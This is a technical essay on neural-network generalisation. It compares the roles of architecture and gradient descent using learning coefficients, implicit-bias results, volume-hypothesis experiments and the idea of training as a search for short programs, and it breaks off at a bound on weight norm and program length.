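Suppose a narrow network, the teacher, produces the correct labels. A wider network, the student, has weights that each take one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. If both networks have one hidden layer, the student computes the teacher's function when some of its hidden units copy the teacher's units and the rest have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those remaining units can then take any of the Q values.

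For example, a teacher network has 5 hidden units and a student has 1,000, and both have 100 inputs and no bias terms. The student has 101,000 weights. It can match the teacher with particular values for 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing weights, which leaves the other 99,500 free. With Q = 16, the probability of drawing such a setting is at least 16^(−1,500), or 2^(−6,000). A typical function that needs exact values for all 101,000 weights is far less likely, with a probability of about 2^(−404,000).

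The theorem turns this probability, p, into a number of examples. The learner draws random students until one fits the whole training set. It would come across a perfect copy of the teacher after about 1/p draws on average, so it is in effect choosing from a class of about 1/p functions, all drawn before it looked at the data. The classical argument for finite classes then applies, and with probability at least 1 − δ the error is below ε if the number of examples N is larger than

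(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

For an error below 10% with 95% confidence, this gives about 42,000 examples. Counting all the student's weights in the classical way would give 2.8 million, and training the narrow network directly would require 14,000. The student therefore needs about three times as many examples as the narrow network because of its extra width, but far fewer than the classical count gives.

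The theorem also establishes a version of the volume hypothesis. In the example, with 42,000 training examples, students with errors of 10% or more very probably make up at most about 0.2% of the settings that fit. With 43,000, that limit falls to about one in eight billion.

The saving is smaller in deeper networks, because switching off a unit requires a zero weight to every teacher unit in the next layer. The saving grows again if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in many modern architectures, because setting that one factor to zero removes the unit's effect on the output.

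Unlike the bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, this theorem shows that certain simple functions are probable, namely those that a narrow network of the same depth can compute. It applies to a real task only if such a network exists for that task. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that explaining the 25% test error of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet would require a teacher with about 159,000 weights and only 5% as many channels per layer as ResNet-50. Nobody has found such a teacher, and they point out that training might fail to find it even if it exists.

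The proof also depends on the weights being discrete, since a continuous weight is never exactly zero. For continuous weights, it has to assume that the data lie some distance from the teacher's boundaries. On randomly generated data, that distance was usually so small that the guarantee was no better. Drawing networks until one fits is also impractical, and researchers have managed it only with training sets of a few dozen examples.

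### The volume around a solution

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with continuous weights by measuring how the volume of nearly optimal settings shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings do almost as well as the best. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced a version of the coefficient that counts only the settings near one solution, so researchers can apply it to a trained network.

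If the loss curves upwards in every direction from the solution, like a bowl, λ is half the number of weights. For example, the loss x² + y² has two weights and is zero only at the origin. The settings with a loss of at most ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. Neural networks generally have directions in which the loss stays flat, which makes λ smaller.

The loss x²y² arises, up to a constant, when a network multiplies its input by a weight x and then by a weight y, and the correct output is always 0. The loss is zero wherever either weight is zero, which gives a cross along the two axes. Within the square from −1 to 1, the region where the loss is below ε has an area of 4√ε × (1 + ln(1/√ε)), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

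| Allowed loss ε | Area for x² + y² | Area for x²y² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.031 | 1.3 | 42 |
| 10^−4 | 0.00031 | 0.22 | 710 |
| 10^−6 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 | 10,000 |

The volume matters for a Bayesian learner, which weights each setting by how well it predicts the data. Its free energy is −log of the average probability that all the settings, weighted by the prior, give to n examples. This is the total log loss of a mixture over weights, just as Solomonoff's predictor is a mixture over programs. If L is the best setting's average loss per example, Watanabe's formula gives

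free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

with smaller terms left out. A setting whose loss per example is higher by ε gives the data a probability smaller by a factor of e^(−nε). Settings within about 1/n of the best therefore contribute nearly everything. Their volume is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), and taking −log gives λ log n.

For small n, a solution with a somewhat higher loss can have a lower free energy if its λ is smaller. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives exact values for a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. One solution arranges five features as the corners of a pentagon, with a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. Another arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. On these two terms alone, the pentagon has the lower free energy up to about 450 examples, and the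 hexagon does after that. The hexagon's λ is higher because three more of its parameters must take definite values, and each adds one half.

### Learning coefficients in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for large networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling weights around the trained solution. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked such estimates against how far they could compress a model before its loss rose by a set amount, which is easier to measure. They used Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, at many points in training. They compressed the models in several ways, such as storing each weight in fewer bits or replacing large tables of weights with products of smaller ones.

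Models with higher estimated λ tended to be less compressible. When compression meant using fewer bits per weight, the relation was close to linear over much of training. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of large models, but it does not confirm their values, because no true value is available for comparison. Even for three-layer networks, an earlier upper bound on λ was sometimes far from the known value, so *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a new one.

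λ is an exponent, so it also leaves out the constant c. The loss 10,000 × (x² + y²) has the same λ as x² + y², but its region of good settings is 10,000 times smaller at every ε. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volume itself at a chosen tolerance, which also takes far fewer samples.

### Why the learning coefficient is not description length

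λ is connected to the number of bits in a description. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the true source of the data exactly, a two-part code like the one in minimum description length is only about λ log n longer than an ideal code that already knows the source. The code gives a short description to any function that occupies a large volume of weight space. As they point out, simplicity in this sense is relative to the architecture's bias, so the same function can have a different λ in another network.

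The learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set, regardless of any pattern in their values, so it does not measure the length of the shortest program. Suppose a model has one weight, the probability that a coin lands heads. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best is proportional to √ε whether the true probability is 0.5 or a number whose binary digits follow no pattern. In both cases λ is 1/2, and the volume-based code needs about 10 bits of precision for a million tosses. But a program can specify 0.5 exactly in a few bits, while a patternless number takes one more bit for every extra binary digit.

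A longer program can even have a lower λ. *Programs as Singularities* (2025), which gives the codes of Turing machines continuous weights, derives upper bounds on λ for programs that correct their own errors. Error correction normally makes a program longer, but it also makes the output less sensitive to small changes in the code, which tends to lower λ.

Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, bring the two quantities together in one formula. They construct a single program that contains a description of a model, such as a network architecture and a prior over its weights. It uses random bits to choose a small cell of weight space, then prints data from the network at the centre of the cell, and narrows the cell as it goes on. The probability that it prints a given set of data is within a factor of about 5 of the probability under the full Bayesian mixture.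 Since this program is one of those in Solomonoff's universal prior M, under certain technical conditions the mixture argument gives

−log M(data) ≤ nL + λ log n + constant

again leaving out a smaller term. The constant includes the length of the model's description, which is paid once, and λ sets a cost that grows slowly with the data. The formula gives only an upper limit, because M also includes every other program, and one of them may describe the data more briefly. It also concerns a learner that averages over all the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point.

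## What gradient descent adds to the architecture's bias

Gradient descent can reach solutions that random sampling would almost never produce, so many researchers look to the training algorithm to explain generalisation. They call the algorithm's preference among perfect fits implicit bias, because the loss contains no term for it. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, reports a common belief that this bias is a key factor in generalisation. But if the volume hypothesis is right, most of the preference comes from the architecture, and drawing random weights until they fit the training data should generalise about as well as gradient descent.

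### Small weights and wide margins

In linear regression, the effect of gradient descent can be worked out exactly. For a training example with features x, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of x, so gradient descent that starts from zero always produces weights that are a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Any other perfect fit gives the same outputs on those inputs, so its weights differ from the ones gradient descent finds by a vector at right angles to every input. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding such a vector increases the sum of squared weights. Gradient descent from zero therefore reaches the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm fit.

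Suppose there is one training example, with features (1, 2) and output 5. The weights fit perfectly whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

| Method | Final weights | Sum of squares | Prediction for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gradient descent from (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 12.2 | 3.4 |
| Adam from (0, 0) | (1.67, 1.67) | 5.6 | 1.67 |

Gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so here both weights move by equal amounts. Adam's solution fits the example just as well but gives a different prediction for the new input.

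A learner that draws weights from a bell curve and keeps those that fit the example gets a different answer each time. The example determines the weights along the direction (1, 2) but not along (2, −1), where the draws remain as random as before. The average of many draws is (1, 2), but a single draw may be far from it. In this model, gradient descent adds a bias that random sampling lacks.

A similar result holds for classification. Suppose a straight boundary can separate two classes, and the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's score for the correct class relative to the other. Larger weights give larger scores and a lower loss, so the weights grow forever. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the direction of the weights still converges, for almost every separable data set and any starting point, if the steps are small enough. The limit is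 the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

Once an example's score m is large, its contribution to the gradient is roughly proportional to e^(−m), so an example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20. The examples nearest the boundary therefore soon determine where it moves. The boundary's direction converges slowly, with the remaining error shrinking only as 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Training can therefore keep changing the boundary long after the model classifies every training example correctly.

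*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several later results on large margins under the logistic loss, including work on neural networks by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li. The known guarantees are weaker for deep networks, and the solution need not have the widest possible margin.

### Low rank from small starting weights

Matrix factorisation is a simple model of a network with several layers. The learner has to recover a matrix from a few measurements, and represents its guess as a product of two or more matrices. The true matrix has low rank, meaning its rows are combinations of a few independent rows. For example, suppose a matrix has first row (2, 1) and second row (1, ?). Any number fits the three known entries, but only 0.5 gives a matrix of rank one.

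The product form can make gradient descent favour low rank. Take a single quantity w that is the product of two equal factors and should reach a target s. With the squared error, up to a constant, w changes at the rate

2w(s − w)

so its growth is slow while w is small. Starting from one millionth, w reaches half its target at time 6.9 if s = 1, but only at time 58 if s = 0.1. If the learner adjusted w directly, it would reach half of either target at time 0.7. The directions of a matrix can behave like separate copies of w. Between about times 10 and 40, the strong direction has been learned and the weak one is still close to zero, so the product is nearly of rank one. If a rank-one matrix already fits the measurements, the error disappears and the other directions have no reason to grow.

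Gradient descent's bias towards low-rank matrices depends on small starting weights. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem that gradient descent on a two-layer network with no nonlinear units recovers a low-rank matrix with high probability. The theorem requires measurements that roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For a width of 100, the variance of the starting weights must also be below about 10^(−27), up to a constant, which is far smaller than in ordinary training. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that explicit penalties on the weights cannot fully reproduce the bias of gradient descent in deeper factorisations.

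### Simple patterns first

Neural networks also tend to learn some parts of a function before others. Devansh Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks trained on images learn simple patterns before they memorise the remaining examples. Researchers use the term "spectral bias" for the tendency to learn the slowly varying, low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts.

A standard approximation for very wide networks assumes that the weights move only slightly during training. The error then splits into separate patterns, each shrinking in proportion to e^(−λt) at its own rate λ. In ordinary ReLU networks, smooth patterns have larger rates than rapidly varying ones, so gradient descent fits the smooth patterns sooner. With rates of 1 and 0.01, for example, 0.7% of the smooth pattern's error is left at time 5, compared with 95% of the other's.

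The order of learning alone does not determine what the network computes once it has fitted every example, but in the same approximation gradient descent ends at a minimum-norm fit. Each pattern adds its squared strength divided by its λ to the squared norm. The rapidly varying pattern adds 100 times as much at the same strength, so the final function contains only as much of it as the training examples require.

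The rates at which gradient descent learns different frequencies depend on the architecture, so spectral bias can't be attributed to the optimiser alone. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks favoured low frequencies before training, so gradient descent seems to preserve this bias more than it creates it.

### Flat minima

Another long-standing explanation is that solutions that generalise well lie in flat valleys of the loss, while those that generalise poorly lie in sharp ravines. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) describes how researchers used this idea to explain why stochastic gradient descent often generalises better with small batches than with large ones, suggesting that the noise from small batches could move the weights out of sharp ravines.

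In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used rescaling to challenge the idea that sharpness determines generalisation. In a ReLU network, we can multiply one layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing the output for any input. For example, suppose a network multiplies a positive input by u and then by v, with the loss (uv − 1)² on an input of 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have zero loss, but the greatest curvature of the loss is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Two networks that generalise identically can thus differ fiftyfold in sharpness, so sharpness measured this way cannot determine generalisation.

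One reply is that gradient descent cannot stay at some of the points that rescaling can reach. Near a minimum with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the error by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1, each step shrinks the error at the flat point to 0.6 times its size, while at the sharp point the error becomes 19 times as large and changes sign. Gradient descent is stable only where the curvature is below 2/η. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* similarly reports that instabilities during training favour flatter solutions. This explains why step size might matter, but it does not show that flatness causes generalisation.

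Researchers can also choose a measure that rescaling does not affect. The probability P(f) from the previous section has this property because it counts every weight setting that gives the function f, flat or sharp. But a function can have a high probability without a large flat region. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, point out that individual minima can be small if many distinct minima generalise about equally well.

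In the large comparison by Jiang and colleagues, measures of flatness predicted generalisation better than the size of the weights did. Flatness and generalisation could be correlated because both depend on something else, and Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, say the causal role of flatness is still debated. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* criticises earlier research for comparing good solutions with slightly better ones without explaining why training avoids the solutions that fit the examples but fail on nearly everything else.

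### Does training select functions by volume?

In an early version of the volume hypothesis, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) argued that high dimensionality helps optimisers find good regions of weight space. If a good region is only 10% wider than a bad one in each of 1,000 directions, its volume is about 10^41 times as large. An optimiser with no preference for good regions would still be far more likely to land in one.

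To test this idea, researchers have produced bad solutions by adding wrongly labelled examples to the training set, then compared the volumes around good and bad solutions. Fan and colleagues note that the volume hypothesis can explain why the bad solutions never appear in ordinary training. But comparing individual regions does not directly test the claim about all perfect fits, because that claim also depends on how many regions of each kind there are.

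*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a reason why training might sample solutions in proportion to their volume in weight space. If the noise in the gradient were constant and equally strong in every direction, the paper's equations for stochastic gradient descent would match those of a physical process that visits weight settings as often as a Bayesian posterior at some temperature predicts. The noise in real networks does not meet this condition, so the match has to be tested.

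In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the comparison for whole functions. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network from different random starting weights, stopping each when it made no training errors. They recorded how each copy labelled a fixed set of test inputs and counted how often each labelling appeared. With two classes and 100 test inputs, for example, about 10^30 labellings are possible, so repeated ones reveal a strong preference.

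They then estimated how often each labelling would appear if they drew random weights and kept only the networks that fitted the training set. The two probabilities were closely related for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The relation also held for Adam and three other variants of stochastic gradient descent. The estimated probabilities under random sampling varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training mostly produced the small group of functions with high probabilities and low error.

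Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of the bias, with smaller effects from the optimiser, batch size and learning rate. However, they could not sample random networks until one fitted the training data, so they used a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly only at infinite width. Probabilities can also agree closely on a scale spanning hundreds of orders of magnitude while average accuracy still differs by a sizeable amount.

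### Guess and check

A more direct test, called guess and check, is to draw networks at random and keep those that fit the training data. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, did this with two-class problems from MNIST and 16 training examples. They also trained networks with pattern search, which uses no gradients, on ten-class problems with 100 to 1,000 examples. With small training sets, these methods generalised about as well as stochastic gradient descent.

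Pattern search is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis than guess and check. It shows that a network can generalise without gradients, but like gradient descent it improves an existing setting of the weights step by step, so the result could still depend on where the search starts and how it moves.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a problem with the gradient-trained networks in this comparison. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every starting weight uniformly from −1 to 1. Weights this large produce large scores, so once a network labels all the examples correctly, its loss is tiny and its gradients almost vanish. Training then practically stops while some examples are still close to the decision boundary.

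Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell 0s from 7s with 16 examples. With the original starting weights, stochastic gradient descent reached an average test accuracy of 83.6%, against 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard choice of starting weights, gradient descent's accuracy rose to 96.3%. Guess and check did not benefit, because rescaling a ReLU layer does not change which class has the higher score. When the team further trained networks that guess and check had found, nearly all improved, even though they already fitted every example.

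The way Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different widths also affected their conclusion. They divided each network's output scores by a measure of the size of its weights, then grouped networks by the resulting loss. Within a group, wider random networks generalised better. Peleg and Hein instead divided the scores by an estimate of how fast they change with the input, which is more closely related to distance from the decision boundary. Wider random networks then generalised worse within a group.

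Average accuracy can be measured without choosing a grouping. In most of the experiments, increasing the width left it about the same for random networks but raised it for networks trained by gradient descent. The share of random settings that fitted the examples also stayed constant. Extra width therefore seems to help mainly through training. Extra depth lowered the accuracy of random networks and either lowered or did not improve that of trained ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

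The largest training sets had 32 examples for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10. If each draw assigned one of two classes to every example at random, matching all 32 labels would take an average of 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, draws. Randomly drawn networks match the labels more often than that, but the number of draws needed still grows too quickly to test much larger training sets. And 32 examples may be too few to rule out most of the functions a random network can compute that generalise badly.

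### Estimating the volume without random draws

Methods from physics can measure volumes too small to find by random sampling. Physicists use entropy, the logarithm of a volume, to compare how many microscopic arrangements of a material have a given energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the idea to a small network that had to separate points on spirals. Among weight settings with no training errors, those in the largest part of weight space had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth.

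Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks. They treated weights somewhat like moving particles and used molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the settings that filled most of the space generally had better test performance than those found by stochastic gradient descent, the opposite of Peleg and Hein's result.

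The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one of the team's examples it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The training sets were also larger than guess and check can handle.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They allowed each weight only two values, −1 and 1, to make the number of possible weight settings finite. Their base network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

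They estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, using the Wang–Landau algorithm. It walks through weight space and keeps a running estimate of g for each pair of accuracies:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually three to nine) and measure both accuracies for the new setting.
2. Move there with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.
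3. Multiply the estimate of g for the pair where the walk now stands by a factor f, which makes a return to that pair less likely.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue, until f is almost 1.

If one pair of accuracies has 1,000 times as many settings as another, random flips will lead to it much more often. The visits even out only when the estimate of g for that pair is also 1,000 times as large. The algorithm can therefore compare the numbers of common and extraordinarily rare settings, but it gives only relative numbers. The team ran several walks in overlapping ranges of accuracy and joined the results. The slowest case took 645 hours.

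Among settings with no training errors, g had a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so a random perfect fit would almost certainly have that accuracy. The team compared this accuracy with that of networks trained by BinaryConnect, which stores a continuous value for each weight, uses only its sign to compute the output, and updates the value by gradient descent. The table gives the results for the base network. The last column divides the error of random sampling by that of full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step.

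| Images | Training examples | Random sampling: accuracy | Full-batch training: accuracy | Small-batch training: accuracy | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 |
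| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 |

On MNIST, the gap between random sampling and full-batch training fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that training provides an essential bias when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows. This would explain why guess and check failed with 32 examples while the molecular simulations supported the volume hypothesis.

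The evidence that gradient descent's advantage shrinks is less clear than the accuracy gap suggests, because the gap between any two learners shrinks as both approach perfect accuracy. On MNIST, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training when both had 30 examples and 2.2 times as many when both had 600, so its relative disadvantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST, its relative disadvantage shrank for all three architectures tested. For a deeper network on MNIST, even the accuracy gap grew, from 8.3 percentage points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600.

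Batch size also affected accuracy. With 600 MNIST images, full-batch training of the base network was 6.8 percentage points more accurate than training in batches of 60, although both used Adam with the same learning rate. Results also varied much more between runs with small batches. The accuracy result is the opposite of what the usual argument about small batches and flat minima predicts, and the difference nearly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. The training procedure can therefore affect the solution substantially even when the architecture and data stay the same, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

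Gradient-based training may sometimes have a worse bias than random sampling from the weights that fit the training data perfectly. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a 2026 conference abstract, compares some networks to a liquid that cools too quickly and hardens into glass. In this comparison, training lowers the loss so fast that the weights get trapped in solutions that generalise badly.

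Pakman and colleagues present their work as a study of the geometry, not a model of large-scale training, because networks with two possible values per weight differ considerably from ordinary ones and 600 examples are very few by modern standards. They also regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions rather than a separate explanation. Which weight settings generalise well depends on the new examples to be labelled, whereas the prior over functions does not.

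### When theory favours each side

Alexander and colleagues proved that random sampling can fail where gradient descent succeeds. In matrix factorisation, as the width grows, the entries of a random product come to resemble independent draws from a bell curve. Knowing that three entries are 2, 1 and 1 then does not help predict the fourth. A learner that discards every random product that does not fit the known entries therefore comes to predict the unknown entry no better than one that draws a single product and ignores the data. If the weights are drawn from a bell curve, the difference between the two learners' chances of success shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

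Greater depth has the opposite effect. When a learner multiplies many random matrices, the product stretches some directions much more than others and ends up close to rank one. Nearly all the products that fit the known entries are also close to rank one, so those entries nearly determine the missing entry. For a true matrix of rank one and suitable measurements, the chance that a random fit generalises badly falls at least as fast as one over the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, random sampling generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased, while gradient descent mostly generalised well across the widths and depths tested.

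These theorems do not cover ordinary ReLU networks. The width result requires units that give opposite outputs for opposite inputs, and it fixes in advance how closely the product must fit. The depth result assumes no nonlinear units and, unlike the width result, rescales the product to a fixed size. The effect of depth also conflicts with Peleg and Hein's experiments, where deeper random networks did worse. This conflict probably arises because a low-rank target suits deep linear products particularly well.

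In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) give a more favourable result for random sampling in ReLU networks. They extend Buzaglo and colleagues' argument, in which many settings of a wide network copy a narrow one, to networks of any depth with continuous weights. They show that the copy still works if every weight varies slightly, and measure the volume of these variations.

Suppose that a network of width w and depth d computes the true function almost exactly, and that the learner draws from the perfect fits of a network with width W and depth D. With n examples, the probability of a noticeable error on a new input is at most about

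w × d × W × D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. If the small network has width 5 and depth 2, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 100,000. The large network has at least nine million weights, so its random fits can generalise with far fewer examples than a count of its weights suggests.

The guarantee also holds when some labels are wrong and the sampled network must fit them too. If a fixed share ε of labels is wrong, the error bound becomes roughly W × ε. At width 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong, even before the omitted factors are included. Zhang and colleagues observed much greater tolerance of wrong labels in trained networks, which often generalise despite them.

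The two theories are compatible because they vary different quantities. Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width grows, so Madhow and Wang's bound grows with W until it gives no information. If the number of examples grows faster than W, the bound improves. Engineers usually increase network size and the amount of data together, so the balance between optimiser and architecture may depend on how fast the network and the dataset each grow.

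## Training as a search for short programs

The explanations so far concern which fits training favours, such as those with small weights, low frequencies or a large volume of weight space. According to the program-synthesis hypothesis, those fits are simple programs, built from reusable parts, that account for the examples, and training finds them with a feasible amount of computation. If so, deep learning achieves something like Solomonoff induction by a completely different method.

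The idea that training is a search for short programs has a long history. In 1997, Schmidhuber searched for short programs that print a network's weights. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on Solomonoff induction, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given talks on related ideas. Many researchers at AI companies find the idea plausible, but it is not the accepted view in machine learning.

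The hypothesis offers a simple explanation of the random-label experiment. Some fairly short program labels real photographs correctly, and training finds something like it. No short program produces random labels, so training has to build the equivalent of a lookup table, which is useless on new images. But Wilson's soft preference for simple fits explains the same result without this hypothesis's distinctive claim that the simple thing inside the network is a program.

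### What counts as a program

Defenders of the hypothesis define a program as a composition of simple pieces that each read only a few inputs. This definition covers the standard models of computation. A Turing machine reads one memory cell at a time, and a gate in a Boolean circuit reads one or two bits. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that could read the whole input could be a lookup table for the whole problem.

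Every neural network is by design a composition of small operations, so the claim must be about what training adds. Defenders compare a trained network to a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose generic grid of logic parts engineers configure after manufacture. The architecture corresponds to the grid, and the learned weights to the configuration.

Under this definition, two networks can compute the same function with different programs. For example, one might store the sum of every pair of numbers below 113, while the other uses a method of addition to work out each sum.

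The hypothesis that training searches for short programs is hard to state exactly, because programs are discrete and weights are continuous. Changing one instruction can change everything a program does, whereas a small change in the weights normally changes a network's output only slightly. If we gradually move the weights from a network that runs program A to one that runs program B, which has an extra subroutine, the behaviour changes smoothly, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine appears. Defenders of the hypothesis acknowledge that they still lack a formal definition of the program in a given set of weights. They see a clue in units that never become active. A network with such units behaves like a smaller one, so its effective size can change with its weights even though its architecture is fixed.

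### Why small Boolean circuits fit into small networks

Universal approximation theorems show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. Textbooks often use these theorems to explain the power of neural networks, but Ebtekar and colleagues call this explanation misleading, because histograms have the same property and are not expected to recognise photographs.

The theorems also allow the network to be impractically large. Ronald DeVore and colleagues proved in 1989 that any continuous method for approximating all smooth functions of d inputs to within an error of ε needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With 100 inputs, r = 2 and an error of 0.1, this is about 10^50 parameters. Networks that work with far fewer must be approximating functions that have additional structure beyond smoothness.

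Composition is one candidate for that structure. Adding two 32-bit numbers by lookup would take a table with 2^64 rows, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Adding them column by column, as children learn to do, takes a Boolean circuit with about 350 gates. A network can copy such a circuit gate by gate. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

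Each gate takes at most one unit and a few weights, so a network with enough layers and a few hundred units can add any two 32-bit numbers. If a small Boolean circuit computes a function, so can a small network. This is a much more useful guarantee than universal approximation, but it only shows that a suitable setting of the weights exists. Most settings compute something else, so the hypothesis also requires a reason why training would find the small circuit.

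### Weight size and Boolean circuit size

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) starts from the minimum circuit size problem, which is to find the smallest Boolean circuit that fits some data. This resembles Solomonoff's preference for short programs but is computable, though no known method is much better than trying circuits one after another.

Jacot studies functions with real-valued outputs, which a Boolean circuit can only approximate. He supposes that the number of gates needed grows like ε^(−γ) as the allowed error ε shrinks. If γ is 3, cutting the error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many gates.

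Jacot's first theorem concerns averages of such functions. Suppose we want the average of a million functions, each of which needs G gates. Computing all of them would take a million times G gates. Jacot instead takes random samples of the functions and combines many crude approximations, which need few gates each, with a few accurate ones, which only have to supply small corrections. When γ is above 2, the accurate circuits account for most of the gates, so the average takes only a constant multiple of G gates, however many functions go into it.

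The functions that a given number of gates can approximate therefore form a nearly convex set, meaning that averages of its members stay in the set or close to it. In a convex problem, a search that keeps going downhill reaches the best solution, because there are no worse local minima to get stuck in. Jacot calls γ > 2 the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the method of averaging random samples, which needs about ε^(−2) samples. He estimates γ at about 18 for language models, based on how slowly their test loss falls as the data grow. This estimate assumes that the models follow the error formula in his theory.

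The second step connects gates to weights. Jacot uses networks with residual connections, called ResNets. In its simplest form, his measure of a network's complexity is

R = sum over all weights of (size of the weight) × (how strongly the output responds to it)

If R is small, most connections are unnecessary. By his informal argument, random pruning can remove all but about (R/ε)² of them and change the output by only about ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections remain, whether the network started with a million or a billion.

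The main theorem, which uses a more complicated version of R, shows that a network with low R can be pruned into a small Boolean circuit, and that a function with small Boolean circuits has a network with low R. Going from a Boolean circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising R might yield a million gates where a thousand would do. The theorem also requires functions that do not change too abruptly, which excludes a sudden step from 0 to 1 even though it takes very few gates.

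Jacot suggests that training a ResNet approximately solves the minimum circuit size problem, but the theorem doesn't establish this. He describes a proof that gradient descent converges to such a solution as a future goal. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights rather than R.

### Weight size and program length

A Boolean circuit has no loops, so it can be much larger than the shortest program for the same function. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies a network that does have loops. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from other positions. This transformer applies the same layers repeatedly and adds a blank position at every step, which gives it unlimited memory, so it can imitate any Turing machine. Each weight has constant precision, meaning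 it is a whole multiple of some small number δ, up to a fixed maximum.

Let s be the sum of the squared weights divided by δ². It is at least the number of non-zero weights, and equals that number if they all have size δ. Musat proves that the smallest s of any such network that computes a function f is approximately

K / log₂ K

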